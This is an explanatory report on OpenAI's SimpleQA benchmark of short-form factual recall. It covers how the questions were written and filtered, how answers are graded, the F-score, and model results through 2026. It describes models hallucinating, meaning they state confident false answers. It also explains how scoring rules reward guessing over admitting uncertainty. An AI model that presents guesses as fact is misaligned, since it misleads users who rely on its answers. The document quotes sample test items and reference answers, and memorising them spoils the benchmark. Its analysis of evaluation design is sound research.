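# OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark (October 2024): how it was designed and built

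## What SimpleQA was meant to measure

SimpleQA tests how reliably language models, the kind of AI system behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, recall facts. It consists of 4,326 short questions, each with one stored answer. OpenAI announced it on 30 October 2024 in a blog post, *Introducing SimpleQA*. Jason Wei, Karina Nguyen and six colleagues at the company described the design more fully the next month in a paper, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. OpenAI has published the questions, the answers and the code for running the test in its *simple-evals* code repository.

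One question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and the reference answer stored in the dataset is Michio Sugeno. Another is whom the British linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985 (Akiko Kumahira). A second language model, the grader, compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

### Hallucination, factuality and recall

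SimpleQA addresses the problem of hallucination, in which a model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example. When asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, named Jack Nicholson, who won in 1976, and added plenty of convincing detail.

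Factuality is whether what a model writes is true. SimpleQA covers one part of it, short-form factuality, which is how often a model correctly answers short questions that each have one checkable answer. In practice the test also targets parametric knowledge, which is what a model can recall from training alone, without search or other tools. The name comes from a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI ran its own models without web browsing, and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned version of the set by Google researchers, makes the restriction explicit. A model with a search engine could look up the Rosenblatt award, so its score would depend largely on how well it searches.

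Wei and colleagues also wanted to find out whether models "know what they know." They describe an ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as it can and declines those where it isn't confident. A wrong answer is therefore worse than declining to answer, although neither gives the user the fact.

People often ask chatbots for long answers, such as explanations or biographies, which may contain dozens of factual claims. To check such an answer, someone has to split it into claims, find evidence for each, and decide how to score any that are vague or half right. They also have to decide how many claims a good answer should contain, since a model could otherwise get a perfect score by stating only one safe fact.

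Automatic graders have had trouble with even moderately long replies. Kamalloo and colleagues examined 86 InstructGPT answers that human judges had rejected and found that 47 contained content no source supported. When used as graders, InstructGPT accepted 30 of those 47 and GPT-4 accepted nine. SimpleQA avoids most of this difficulty by asking for a single fact in each question.

### Why the older question sets stopped working

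Short factual questions were an established format by 2024. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains 95,000 question-answer pairs from trivia enthusiasts, along with documents containing evidence for the answers. The better of its two baseline systems scored 40%, compared with 80% for people. In 2019, Google researchers published Natural Questions, which used questions that people had typed into Google's search engine. In 2024, Wei and colleagues called both sets saturated, meaning that strong models scored too high for the results to distinguish between them.

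Part of the problem was that Natural Questions was usually marked by string matching, which gives credit only when a response matches an entry on a stored list. For the question of what Beijing was previously called, the list had "Peking" but not "Jicheng", an older name that is also correct. Kamalloo and colleagues had people judge 12 models' answers to 301 questions from an open version of the set. InstructGPT's score rose from 12.6% under string matching to 71.4% under human judgement. With worked examples in its prompt, it rose from 33.9% to 75.8% and overtook the system that string matching had ranked first. Five of the 12 models scored between 71.4% and 75.8% under human judgement, a spread of about 13 questions.

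Many of the questions were also hard to grade against a fixed answer key. The two human judges disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers, mostly where a question was ambiguous, called for a list, or had an answer that changes over time, such as the latest series of *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*. SimpleQA's rules exclude such questions.

In his 2024 essay *Successful language model evals*, Wei recalls using Natural Questions for a long time and giving it up after GPT-4 arrived. By then, when GPT-4 and the answer key disagreed, the key was more likely to be wrong. After that point, a better model has little room to show that it is better, and a higher score might only mean that a model reproduces more of the key's mistakes.

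### The four aims

OpenAI had four aims for SimpleQA: correct reference answers; varied topics, from science and technology to TV shows and video games; difficulty for the best models; and speed and ease of use, which the company calls "good researcher UX" (user experience). Three of the four closely match advice in Wei's essay on why some evaluations catch on with researchers while others fade.

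| Advice in Wei's essay | SimpleQA's answer to it |
|---|---|
| Have at least 1,000 examples | 4,326 questions |
| Make few mistakes | Two AI trainers, OpenAI's name for its paid annotators, had to agree on each reference answer; OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the set is still faulty |
| Offer a single headline number | An F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly |
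| Keep it easy to run | Short questions, short answers, and a grader that runs through a commercial model interface |
| Grade very accurately | Questions that allow only one answer, so that the grader has little to interpret |
| Avoid quick saturation | Adversarial collection: trainers kept only questions that at least one of the chosen OpenAI models got wrong |

A model may answer the same question differently on different runs, so its score varies, but it varies less on a larger set of questions. For a model that averages 40%, the standard deviation of the score is at most about 0.7 percentage points on 4,326 questions, assuming that the answers vary independently. On 1,000 questions, it is at most about 1.5 points. The larger set is therefore much better for comparing two versions of a model whose scores differ by two points.

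The paper proposes the F-score as the headline number, but the results table in *simple-evals* gives one SimpleQA figure per model, and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (28.9) and Claude 3 Opus (23.5) that figure is the paper's percentage of correct answers. This percentage is easy to understand, but it gives no credit to a model that declines to answer instead of inventing a name, and detecting that behavior was half of SimpleQA's purpose.

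SimpleQA was at first as difficult as OpenAI wanted. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly, and o1-preview, the best model in the paper, answered 42.7%. These scores are low partly because the trainers threw out questions that all the chosen models could answer, so they don't show how often GPT-4o erred on everyday questions. Scores then rose fairly quickly. In OpenAI's table, a preview of GPT-4.5 from February 2025, four months after the benchmark's release, scored 62.5%, almost 20 points above o1-preview. OpenAI stopped updating the table in July 2025.

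Other researchers still adopted the test. *HalluLens* (2025), a separate hallucination benchmark, presents SimpleQA as a replacement for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and *SimpleQA Verified* says SimpleQA quickly became an industry standard.

SimpleQA fits less well with another point in Wei's essay, that an evaluation should test something meaningful. It is debatable how much it matters whether a model can name Bernard Comrie's wife. Broad recall of facts is useful, but OpenAI's criteria did not require questions that users were likely to ask. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a later recall test, FACTS Parametric, whose designers instead started with questions that reflected the interests of many users and then filtered them for difficulty.

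Wei also warns about contamination, which happens when test questions spread across the internet and end up in training data. He favours a suggestion by Chris Manning, a Stanford computer scientist, to keep a private set of questions alongside the public one and watch for models that score very differently on the two. The SimpleQA paper describes no private set. This is an awkward omission for a test of recall, because a model that has memorised the published answers looks just like one that learned the facts elsewhere.

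### What the narrow scope gave up

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that asking only short questions limits what SimpleQA measures. They left open whether improvement on short answers carries over to long ones, and whether models that give accurate short answers also tend to write accurate long responses. If neither is true, a rising SimpleQA score is little evidence of greater accuracy in the biographies and explanations that people request.

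Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested the link by asking models for the same facts in both forms. Their framework, SLAQ, uses 600 Wikipedia articles, half of them widely read and half obscure. For each article, an OpenAI model wrote five short questions and one long query asking for all five facts, giving 3,000 short questions and 600 long queries. The researchers checked these by hand and corrected 77. They then tested 16 models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters on both forms, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge. Its judgments matched a human annotator's on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones.

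Most models got between 30% and 50% of the facts right in either form. All but the two smallest did better on the short questions. For nearly every model, 73% to 78% of the facts were either right in both forms or wrong in both, and wrong in both was more common.

Even with agreement of that size, a model can get many facts right in short form but wrong in long form. Suppose a model gets 45% of facts right in short form and 40% in long form, and the two results match on 75% of facts. Then 30% of the facts are right in both forms, 45% are wrong in both, 15% are right only in short form, and 10% are right only in long form. If the two forms were unrelated, the results would match on only 51% of facts, so short-form results do help predict long-form ones. But a third of the facts this model gets right in short form (15 out of 45) are wrong in long form.

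Order also seemed to matter. Accuracy in the long answers fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests at once puts a growing load on the model. They also report a momentum effect. The chance of getting the next fact right was 57% after four correct facts in a row and 24% after three errors in a row, compared with a baseline of 30%. These figures may reflect the mix of topics, half of which were obscure and half popular. A model that knows one topic well and another badly will produce runs of right and wrong answers even if no answer influences the next.

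SLAQ gives good reason to doubt that a model that recalls a fact in a short answer will also get it right in a long one. But it doesn't settle the question the SimpleQA paper left open, which is whether models that rank high on short answers also rank high on long ones, because SLAQ's alignment scores compare each model only with itself. Its long queries also list the five facts to cover, which makes them much more specific than an open request for a biography. The study included no frontier models and no SimpleQA questions, so Obaid ul Islam and colleagues' suggestion that this level of consistency is intrinsic to modern language models goes further than tests on small ones can support. SLAQ also scores every answer as right or wrong, with no separate grade for declining to answer.

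There is some evidence that caution, at least, carries over from short questions to long-form writing. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used short questions to train models to refuse when they lacked an answer. One of the models, Qwen3-4B, then refused about 30% of the requests in FactScore, a test of long-form writing, where it might otherwise have made unsupported claims. Across the long-form tests, the trained models were more accurate but made fewer claims per response. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a reader values the missing detail.

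Length itself appears to be one reason long responses contain false claims. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that the share of true claims gradually declines as responses get longer. The amount of preceding text did not explain the decline, since new responses stayed about equally accurate regardless of how much came before them. A test whose answers are a name or a date cannot measure this effect.

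One way to address the gap is to add a separate test for long answers. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model released in August 2026, pairs the cleaned SimpleQA set with FACTS Grounding, a set of 860 tasks in which a model writes a long answer based on a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments). Because the document supplies the facts, FACTS Grounding checks whether the model sticks to its source. Neither test covers long answers written from memory, which Wei and colleagues were asking about.

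## How the questions were written and selected

OpenAI hired AI trainers to browse the web and write SimpleQA's questions from what they found. Wei and colleagues required each question to have one answer that would stay true over time and that a web page supported. The question also had to be answerable as of 31 December 2023, and at least one OpenAI model had to get it wrong. Every question then went through automatic checks and a review by a second trainer.

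### From a fact to a question

The question "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" has at least two true answers, Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin. If only one were stored, a grader could mark the other wrong, so trainers had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead. For the same reason, they had to ask for the year or the date something happened rather than "when".

A question about the partner of Meredith, the main character of the hospital drama *Grey's Anatomy*, had to name a season, such as Season 13, because her partner could change between seasons. Questions about films, video games and sports usually needed a similar detail to fix the answer. Wei and colleagues banned adding "as of 2023" to questions with changing answers because it would have made the dataset "somewhat contrived". The rule pushed trainers towards settled facts, such as birth dates, old awards and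 particular episodes, and away from the changing facts that people often need to look up.

The 2023 limit was meant to make comparisons between models fair. A model learns from data collected up to some date, its knowledge cutoff, and can't recall anything later. Because no question depends on events after 2023, a model with newer data has no advantage over one whose data ends in December 2023. A model with an earlier cutoff could still miss a few facts from between its cutoff and the end of 2023.

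For each question, the trainer supplied a reference answer and a link to a page that supported it. OpenAI then used prompts with a few worked examples to have ChatGPT check the question for missing units, an answer that might change, or more than one answer. Trainers revised whatever ChatGPT flagged, and ChatGPT then tidied the grammar and punctuation.

### A second answer

Another trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer and gave one to three sources. This trainer also said whether the question had a single, indisputable answer and whether that answer would stay the same. ChatGPT judged whether the two trainers' answers matched.

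A question stayed in the set only if the two trainers' answers matched, the second trainer said yes on both points, and the sources came from at least two different websites. For example, if both trainers answer "Chicago" when asked which city the Obamas met in, and both cite only Wikipedia, the question fails unless the second trainer adds another source, such as a newspaper article.

Many websites copy from Wikipedia and can repeat its mistakes, so two websites are not always independent sources. Requiring two still gives some protection against an error on a single page, and the second answer protects against a trainer misreading a page. Wei and colleagues don't report how many questions each filter removed, so it is hard to say which filter improved the dataset most.

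### The difficulty rule

SimpleQA's questions were collected adversarially, which meant that at least one OpenAI model had to answer a question incorrectly before it went to a second trainer. While writing a question, the first trainer looked at four responses from OpenAI models and marked each as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If none was incorrect, the trainer had to drop the question and write another.

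For most of the project, all four responses came from GPT-4 models released at different times. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one of these with GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. This let in some easier questions, because a question that every GPT-4 model answered correctly could now qualify if GPT-3.5 got it wrong. Wei and colleagues wanted the set to be somewhat informative about smaller models too.

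OpenAI's blog post described the rule more loosely, saying that "most questions" had to induce hallucinations from either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. The model names don't necessarily conflict, since GPT-4o could have been one of the GPT-4 models, but the paper applies the rule to every question. The paper is more detailed, so it is probably more reliable.

The rule kept many questions that GPT-4 could usually answer, and mainly removed those it answered reliably. If each of the four responses independently has a 75% chance of being right, and every wrong response is an attempt, the chance that all four are right is 0.75⁴, or about 32%, so the question passes 68% of the time. Even at 90% accuracy, it passes 34% of the time.

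How far this lowers a model's score depends on how its knowledge is spread. Take a model that would get 75% of all the trainers' draft questions right, and suppose that the four responses all come from this model:

| What the model knows before filtering | Its score on the questions that pass |
|---|---|
| A 75% chance on every question | 75% |
| Always right on half, a 50% chance on the rest | 50% |
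| Always right on three quarters, always wrong on the rest | 0% |

In the top row, the filter discards questions at random, so a fresh run still gives 75%. In the bottom row, it discards every question the model can answer. Real models fall somewhere in between, so GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary questions can't be calculated from its 38%. Two days after its article on the release, The Decoder (2024), an AI news site, published a correction explaining that the low scores applied to particularly hard questions and not to the models' overall abilities.

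The rule did not count a refusal as a mistake, so a question that all four models declined to answer could not enter the set. This makes sense for a test of hallucination, but it may be part of the reason GPT-4o declined only 1% of SimpleQA questions. The rule also favoured questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that gave the true answer would be marked wrong. The second trainer's answer was the main safeguard against this.

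### Were the questions hard only for OpenAI's models?

A set of questions built from GPT-4's mistakes might be easy for a model with different gaps in its knowledge, so Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude models. They concluded that SimpleQA was probably hard for frontier models in general, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 28.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o.

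The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35% of the questions. Of those it attempted, it got 44.5% right, against 38.0% for GPT-4o. That doesn't prove it could answer more questions correctly, since it may have declined the ones it was least likely to get right. But if it had answered every question it declined, it would have needed to get only about 27% of them right to match GPT-4o's overall score.

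SimpleQA was clearly not easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would have scored only 44.5% even if it had done as well on the questions it declined as on the others. But this check can't rule out a handicap of several points for the models whose mistakes were used to select the questions.

Later evidence suggests that such handicaps exist. When Google's researchers cut SimpleQA down to the 1,000 questions of *SimpleQA Verified*, they repeatedly favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got wrong. Of the 13 models they tested, three had significantly lower F-scores on the new set than on the old one: GPT-4o, by 3.5 points, and two newer Claude models, by 4.0 and 4.4 points. Newer Gemini models showed no significant drop. The researchers also removed faulty questions and rebalanced the topics, which may account for some of the difference.

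### What the finished set contains

Wei and colleagues used ChatGPT to sort the 4,326 questions by topic. Science and technology was the largest topic with 858 questions, followed by politics with 709 and art with 550. Together these make up just under half of the set.

| Type of answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Date | 32.8% |
| Person | 24.1% |
| Number | 15.3% |
| Place | 9.9% |
| Other | 18.0% |

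Dates suited the rules because they rarely change and are easy to compare with a stored answer. They are also easy to get slightly wrong. For example, one SimpleQA question is about the day in 2018 when Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified gold, and a model may give the right year but the wrong day.

The sources were much less varied than the topics. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 questions, or roughly four in five. The next most common sources were fandom.com, which hosts fan-written encyclopedias of shows and games, with 410 questions, British university sites with 154, and the film database IMDb with 121. Since developers routinely train language models on Wikipedia, most SimpleQA questions probably cover material that a model has already processed in training. A wrong answer therefore suggests that the model failed to retain or retrieve a detail, rather than that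 the detail was missing from its training data.

### The Colombian municipalities

Google's researchers found much more repetition than the spread of topics suggests. SimpleQA has 119 questions (2.7% of the set) about when Colombian municipalities, such as Tipacoque, Motavita and Turbo, were founded. Eight more are about the codes of regional transport offices in India, and seven are about which episode of *South Park* something happens in.

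The researchers suspected that the trainers had poor incentives, although OpenAI released no trainer IDs to show who wrote each question. Their explanation is plausible, because a trainer whose question failed to make a model fail had to start again. Anyone who noticed that GPT-4 struggled with the founding dates of small Colombian towns had found a reliable template. OpenAI's filters could not catch the repetition because they checked each question on its own, and all 119 could have a single, permanent, well-sourced answer.

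To reduce this overlap, Google's researchers first removed 1,231 questions, or 28.5% of the set, so that no two shared a source page. They then compared the wording and meaning of the remaining questions and removed another 431 that were too similar. The 28.5% shows how often trainers returned to the same page, but it overstates the real repetition, since one Wikipedia article can support quite different questions, such as where a singer was born and which award she won.

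The repetition also affects OpenAI's claim that having 4,326 questions keeps variance low. The claim holds if it refers only to variance between runs of the same model. Each question goes to the model separately, so random differences between runs largely cancel out, however similar the questions are.

Related questions can make the score a less precise estimate of how well a model would do on other questions of this kind. For a model that scores 40%, the standard error would again be about 0.7 percentage points if all 4,326 questions were unrelated. But if a model knows either all the Colombian founding dates or none of them, it gets those 119 questions all right or all wrong, which can move the score by 2.7 points. That would raise the standard error to about 1.5 points, roughly what 1,000 unrelated questions would give.

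It is extreme to assume that a model would answer either all of the cluster's questions correctly or all of them incorrectly. If answers within the cluster had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be just under 1 point, though other, smaller clusters would add to it. A two-point gap between two models is therefore weaker evidence than the size of the set implies, particularly if one of them has learned a lot about Colombia.

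The repetition made little difference to at least one model's score. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F-score of 55.1% on the full set and 54.4% after Google's researchers removed all 1,662 overlapping questions. Part of that small drop may have occurred because the researchers preferred to keep harder questions.

### How long the questions stayed hard

Without search, scores on the original set have risen, but not steadily. In OpenAI's table, GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 scored 24.2%, three versions of GPT-4o scored between 38.8% and 40.1%, and GPT-4.5 reached 62.5% in February 2025. GPT-4.1, released two months later, scored 41.6%, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 16.8%. Newer models often improve at reasoning or coding without getting better at recalling obscure facts.

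Model size seems to matter a great deal. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on two models, gives SimpleQA Verified scores of 57.9% for the larger and 34.1% for the smaller, and attributes the gap to the larger model's greater capacity to store knowledge. More reasoning before answering also helped, as the larger model scored 45.0% with reasoning turned off. However, OpenAI's o3 scored about 49% on the original SimpleQA set at every reasoning setting.

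The best 2026 scores are in the mid-seventies on both sets. On the original, ERNIE 5.0, from the Chinese company Baidu, leads Wizwand's online results table, *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, with 74.0%. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) cites the 2024 SimpleQA paper for this test, which confirms that it used the original questions. On SimpleQA Verified, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (December 2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports 75.6% for Gemini 3 Pro's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

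The table shows the percentage of all questions that each model answered correctly, roughly in order of release.

| Model | Original SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 34.4 | Wei and colleagues; *SimpleQA Verified* |
| GPT-4.5 | 62.5 | – | OpenAI |
| o3 | 49.4 | 51.6 | OpenAI; *SimpleQA Verified* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | 54.5 | Wizwand; Google DeepMind |
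| GPT-5 | 51.3 | 50.9 | Wizwand; *SimpleQA Verified* |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.3 | 72.1 | Wizwand; Google DeepMind |
| ERNIE 5.0 | 74.0 | – | Wizwand |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 46.2 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 75.6 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 45.3 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | 57.9 | *DeepSeek-V4* |

Gemini 3.1 Pro dates from February 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a newer flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, from October, so the current top score may well be higher than 75.6%.

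Companies' scores differ partly because some models guess more often than others. The research institute Epoch AI runs its own tests on the cleaned set and reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026 Epoch began telling models that "this is a guessing game, not a test" and that wrong answers carried no penalty. Refusals fell from an average of 15% to under 1% in the models it retested. The change allows a fairer comparison of what models can recall, but the test no longer measures whether they decline questions they would get wrong.

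Contamination may also explain some of the rise. Epoch suspects it in one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct. Google DeepMind guards against it in FACTS Parametric by keeping 1,052 questions private and publishing the other 1,052.

Most of SimpleQA's difficulty disappears when models can search the web. Google's researchers report nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools. This is to be expected, because when OpenAI built SimpleQA, one trainer found each answer on the web and a second trainer found it again.

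## How answers are graded and scored

A response to a SimpleQA question is correct if it fully contains the reference answer without contradicting it, and incorrect if it contradicts that answer in any way. It is not attempted if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it. Wei and colleagues illustrate these grades with a question asking which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's football World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

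| Response | Grade |
|---|---|
| "Wout Weghorst" | Correct |
| Weghorst, with the minutes of his two goals | Correct |
| "Virgil van Dijk" | Incorrect |
| "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" | Incorrect |
| Weghorst, and perhaps van Dijk too, but not sure | Incorrect |
| "I don't know the answer to that question" | Not attempted |
| Advice to look the scorer up online | Not attempted |

Naming both players counts as incorrect because van Dijk didn't score. Otherwise, a model could list the whole Dutch squad and be marked correct.

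The grader marks a wrong answer incorrect even when it comes with a hedge such as "I am not totally sure." It also marks a right answer correct despite a hedge. If hedged wrong answers counted as not attempted, a model could hedge every response and get credit for its right answers without being penalized for its wrong ones.

### What the grader sees and returns

The grader is a ChatGPT model. Its prompt contains the question, the reference answer and the response, and it returns A for correct, B for incorrect or C for not attempted. The prompt doesn't include the web pages behind the reference answer, so the grader can only check whether the response agrees with that answer.

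The grading prompt includes worked examples, many about the names of Barack Obama's daughters, Malia and Sasha. "Malia" alone is graded incorrect, but a response that gives Malia and admits to not knowing the other name counts as not attempted. Numbers have to be right to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If a paper has 120k citations, 115k and 124k are correct and 113k is incorrect, while "more than 50k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the figure. Misspelled names are accepted if it is clear who is meant.

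Google's researchers kept the three grades in *SimpleQA Verified* but changed when a response counts as not attempted instead of incorrect. Suppose a question asks for the names of someone's two daughters, and a response offers three possible pairs without choosing one. Under OpenAI's prompt, this response is incorrect, while under Google's it is not attempted. It earns no credit either way, but the penalty is smaller under Google's prompt.

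### Combining the grades into one score

Let c, i and n be the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. SimpleQA has two basic measures:

- Overall correct is c / (c + i + n), the share of all questions that the model answered correctly.
- Correct given attempted is c / (c + i), the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly.

The F-score is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two numbers. It simplifies to:

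F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

A wrong answer adds two to the denominator of this fraction and an unattempted question adds one, so the penalty for declining is half the penalty for being wrong. A model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. Wei and colleagues point out that a model that is right on 80% of its attempts can get the same score by answering only about 19% of all questions correctly. Such a model could decline roughly three quarters of the questions.

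### When guessing pays

The F-score still rewards a lot of guessing. Wei and colleagues credit this objection to Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, who showed that a model should always guess if it is more than 50% sure of its answer. Suppose a model attempts a question it would otherwise have declined, with an even chance of being right. A correct answer adds two to the numerator, so the numerator grows by one on average. The denominator also grows by one, because an attempted question counts twice there and an unattempted one counts once. Adding one to both parts of a fraction smaller than 1 makes it larger, so the expected score goes up.

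The same reasoning gives the exact break-even point, which is lower than 50%. If the chance of being right is q, the expected score after the attempt is:

(2c + 2q) / (2c + 2i + n + 1)

This is higher than the old score whenever q is greater than c / (2c + 2i + n), which is F/2. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so its break-even point was about 19%. A guess with a one-in-five chance of being right would therefore raise its expected score.

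Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy proved the general result in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014), which studied the same kind of score for programs that decide which items belong to a category. If a program's probabilities are accurate, the best cut-off is half the highest F-score it can achieve. Since no F-score exceeds 100%, the best cut-off never exceeds 50%.

The cut-off therefore depends on how the model does on the rest of the test. Claude 3 Haiku, with an F-score of 8.2%, would gain from any guess with more than about a 4% chance of being right. Lipton and colleagues also showed that a program that can't distinguish which items are more likely to be right should accept all of them. On SimpleQA, a model that can't predict which of its answers are more likely to be right gets its best F-score by answering every question.

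### Subtracting points for wrong answers

Wei and colleagues suggest an alternative without this loophole. A correct answer earns 1 point, an unattempted question earns 0 and a wrong answer loses p points, and the score is the average over all questions. An answer with probability q of being right then earns q − p(1 − q) points on average, which is positive when q is greater than p / (1 + p). A model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% sure when p = 1, 75% sure when p = 3 and 90% sure when p = 9.

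The break-even point is now the same for every model and every question. But the choice of p is somewhat arbitrary, as Wei and colleagues concede. Naming the wrong goalscorer in a pub quiz does less harm than giving the wrong drug dose, so the same p can't suit both.

### The first results

The paper reports results for eight models. The last column below shows their scores recalculated with p = 1, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect.

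| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | Correct given attempted | F-score | Score with p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 8.2 | −14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 75.0 | 19.3 | 22.9 | 9.2 | −13.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 39.6 | 36.9 | 38.8 | 29.3 | −13.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 44.5 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 0.9 | 90.5 | 8.7 | 8.6 | −81.9 |
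| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.6 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 28.5 | 63.4 | 11.3 | 9.4 | −55.3 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | −5.4 |

The paper lists GPT-4o's "correct given attempted" score as 38.0%, but its other figures, 38.2% correct and 99.0% attempted, give about 38.6%. The listed score must be a mistake, because leaving out unattempted questions can't lower the percentage correct.

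GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku have almost the same F-score, although GPT-4o mini answered 90.5% of the questions wrong and Haiku only 19.6%. Haiku declined to answer far more often, but this barely helps its F-score because it got so few questions right. With a penalty of p = 1 for wrong answers, Haiku scores 67 points higher.

The penalty also changes the order of the stronger models. GPT-4o has a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but scores well below it with p = 1. At that penalty, GPT-4o also scores below Claude 3 Haiku, which answered only one question in 20 correctly. GPT-4o stays ahead of Haiku when p is below about 0.8.

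All eight scores are negative with p = 1, so a model that declined every question would have come first. The scores are negative partly because the questions were filtered for difficulty, so they are weak evidence of how well the models answer ordinary questions.

OpenAI's o1 models, which spend more time reasoning before they respond, declined more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI suggested that they may use the extra reasoning to recognise when they don't know an answer. If so, the reasoning helped o1-mini only a little, because the model declined 28.5% of the questions and got most of the rest wrong.

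### Do models know how sure they should be?

A model can follow a break-even rule only if it can estimate its chance of being right. Wei and colleagues tested this with two measures of calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

In one test, OpenAI asked each model for its best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%, then sorted the answers into 15 confidence bands and calculated the accuracy in each. A perfectly calibrated model would be right on 75% of the answers it gave with 75% confidence. Answers given with higher confidence were more often correct, but accuracy was consistently well below the stated confidence.

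The other test measured confidence by how often a model repeated an answer, rather than by the confidence it stated. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times, at a setting that let the answers vary, and took the most common answer. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives in 60 of 100 attempts should be right about 60% of the time. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal.

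In both tests, o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini, and GPT-4o better than GPT-4o mini. Repetition looks like the more reliable signal, at least for o1-preview, but asking every question 100 times takes a lot of computation. The researchers grouped answers by matching their text, which could count "October 23, 2018" and "23 October 2018" as different answers and make a model look less consistent than it was.

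### Accuracy or restraint?

SimpleQA's third grade is only useful if people look at it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post, illustrates what a plain accuracy score hides by comparing two of the company's small models:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 29.7 |

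For every 100 questions, o4-mini got two more right than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini and 49 more wrong. It has higher accuracy but a lower F-score, so the F-score does discourage the most extreme guessing. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer (p = 1), o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

Models with similar F-scores can still give wrong answers at very different rates. On Google's cleaned set, Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28.2, but Claude answered about 16% of the questions wrong and Gemini about 69%. Their scores were similar because Gemini also answered more questions correctly (27.8%, compared with 19.2%).

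In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy scores are one reason models keep hallucinating. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, a guess can only raise the score. They looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They doubt that another specialised hallucination test would help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses.

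Their remedy is to tell the model the scoring rule. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above some threshold t, and the model would lose t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This is the penalty scheme Wei and colleagues described, written in terms of the threshold. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Stating the threshold lets a good model adjust and do well at every threshold. Otherwise, whether a cautious or a bold model scores better can depend on the penalty.

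Kalai's group tested the idea on SimpleQA for a 2026 paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations*. The guide to its code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, describes the set-up. The group asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all 4,326 questions, and used GPT-4.1 with SimpleQA's grading prompt to grade the responses. Each model received the questions both with and without the scoring rule. The penalties for a wrong answer were 0, 1, 3 and 9, corresponding to thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%.

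Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that all four models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% each scored worse than it would have by declining every question. At the 75% threshold, this means that fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right. This fits the overconfidence that Wei and colleagues had found in older models.

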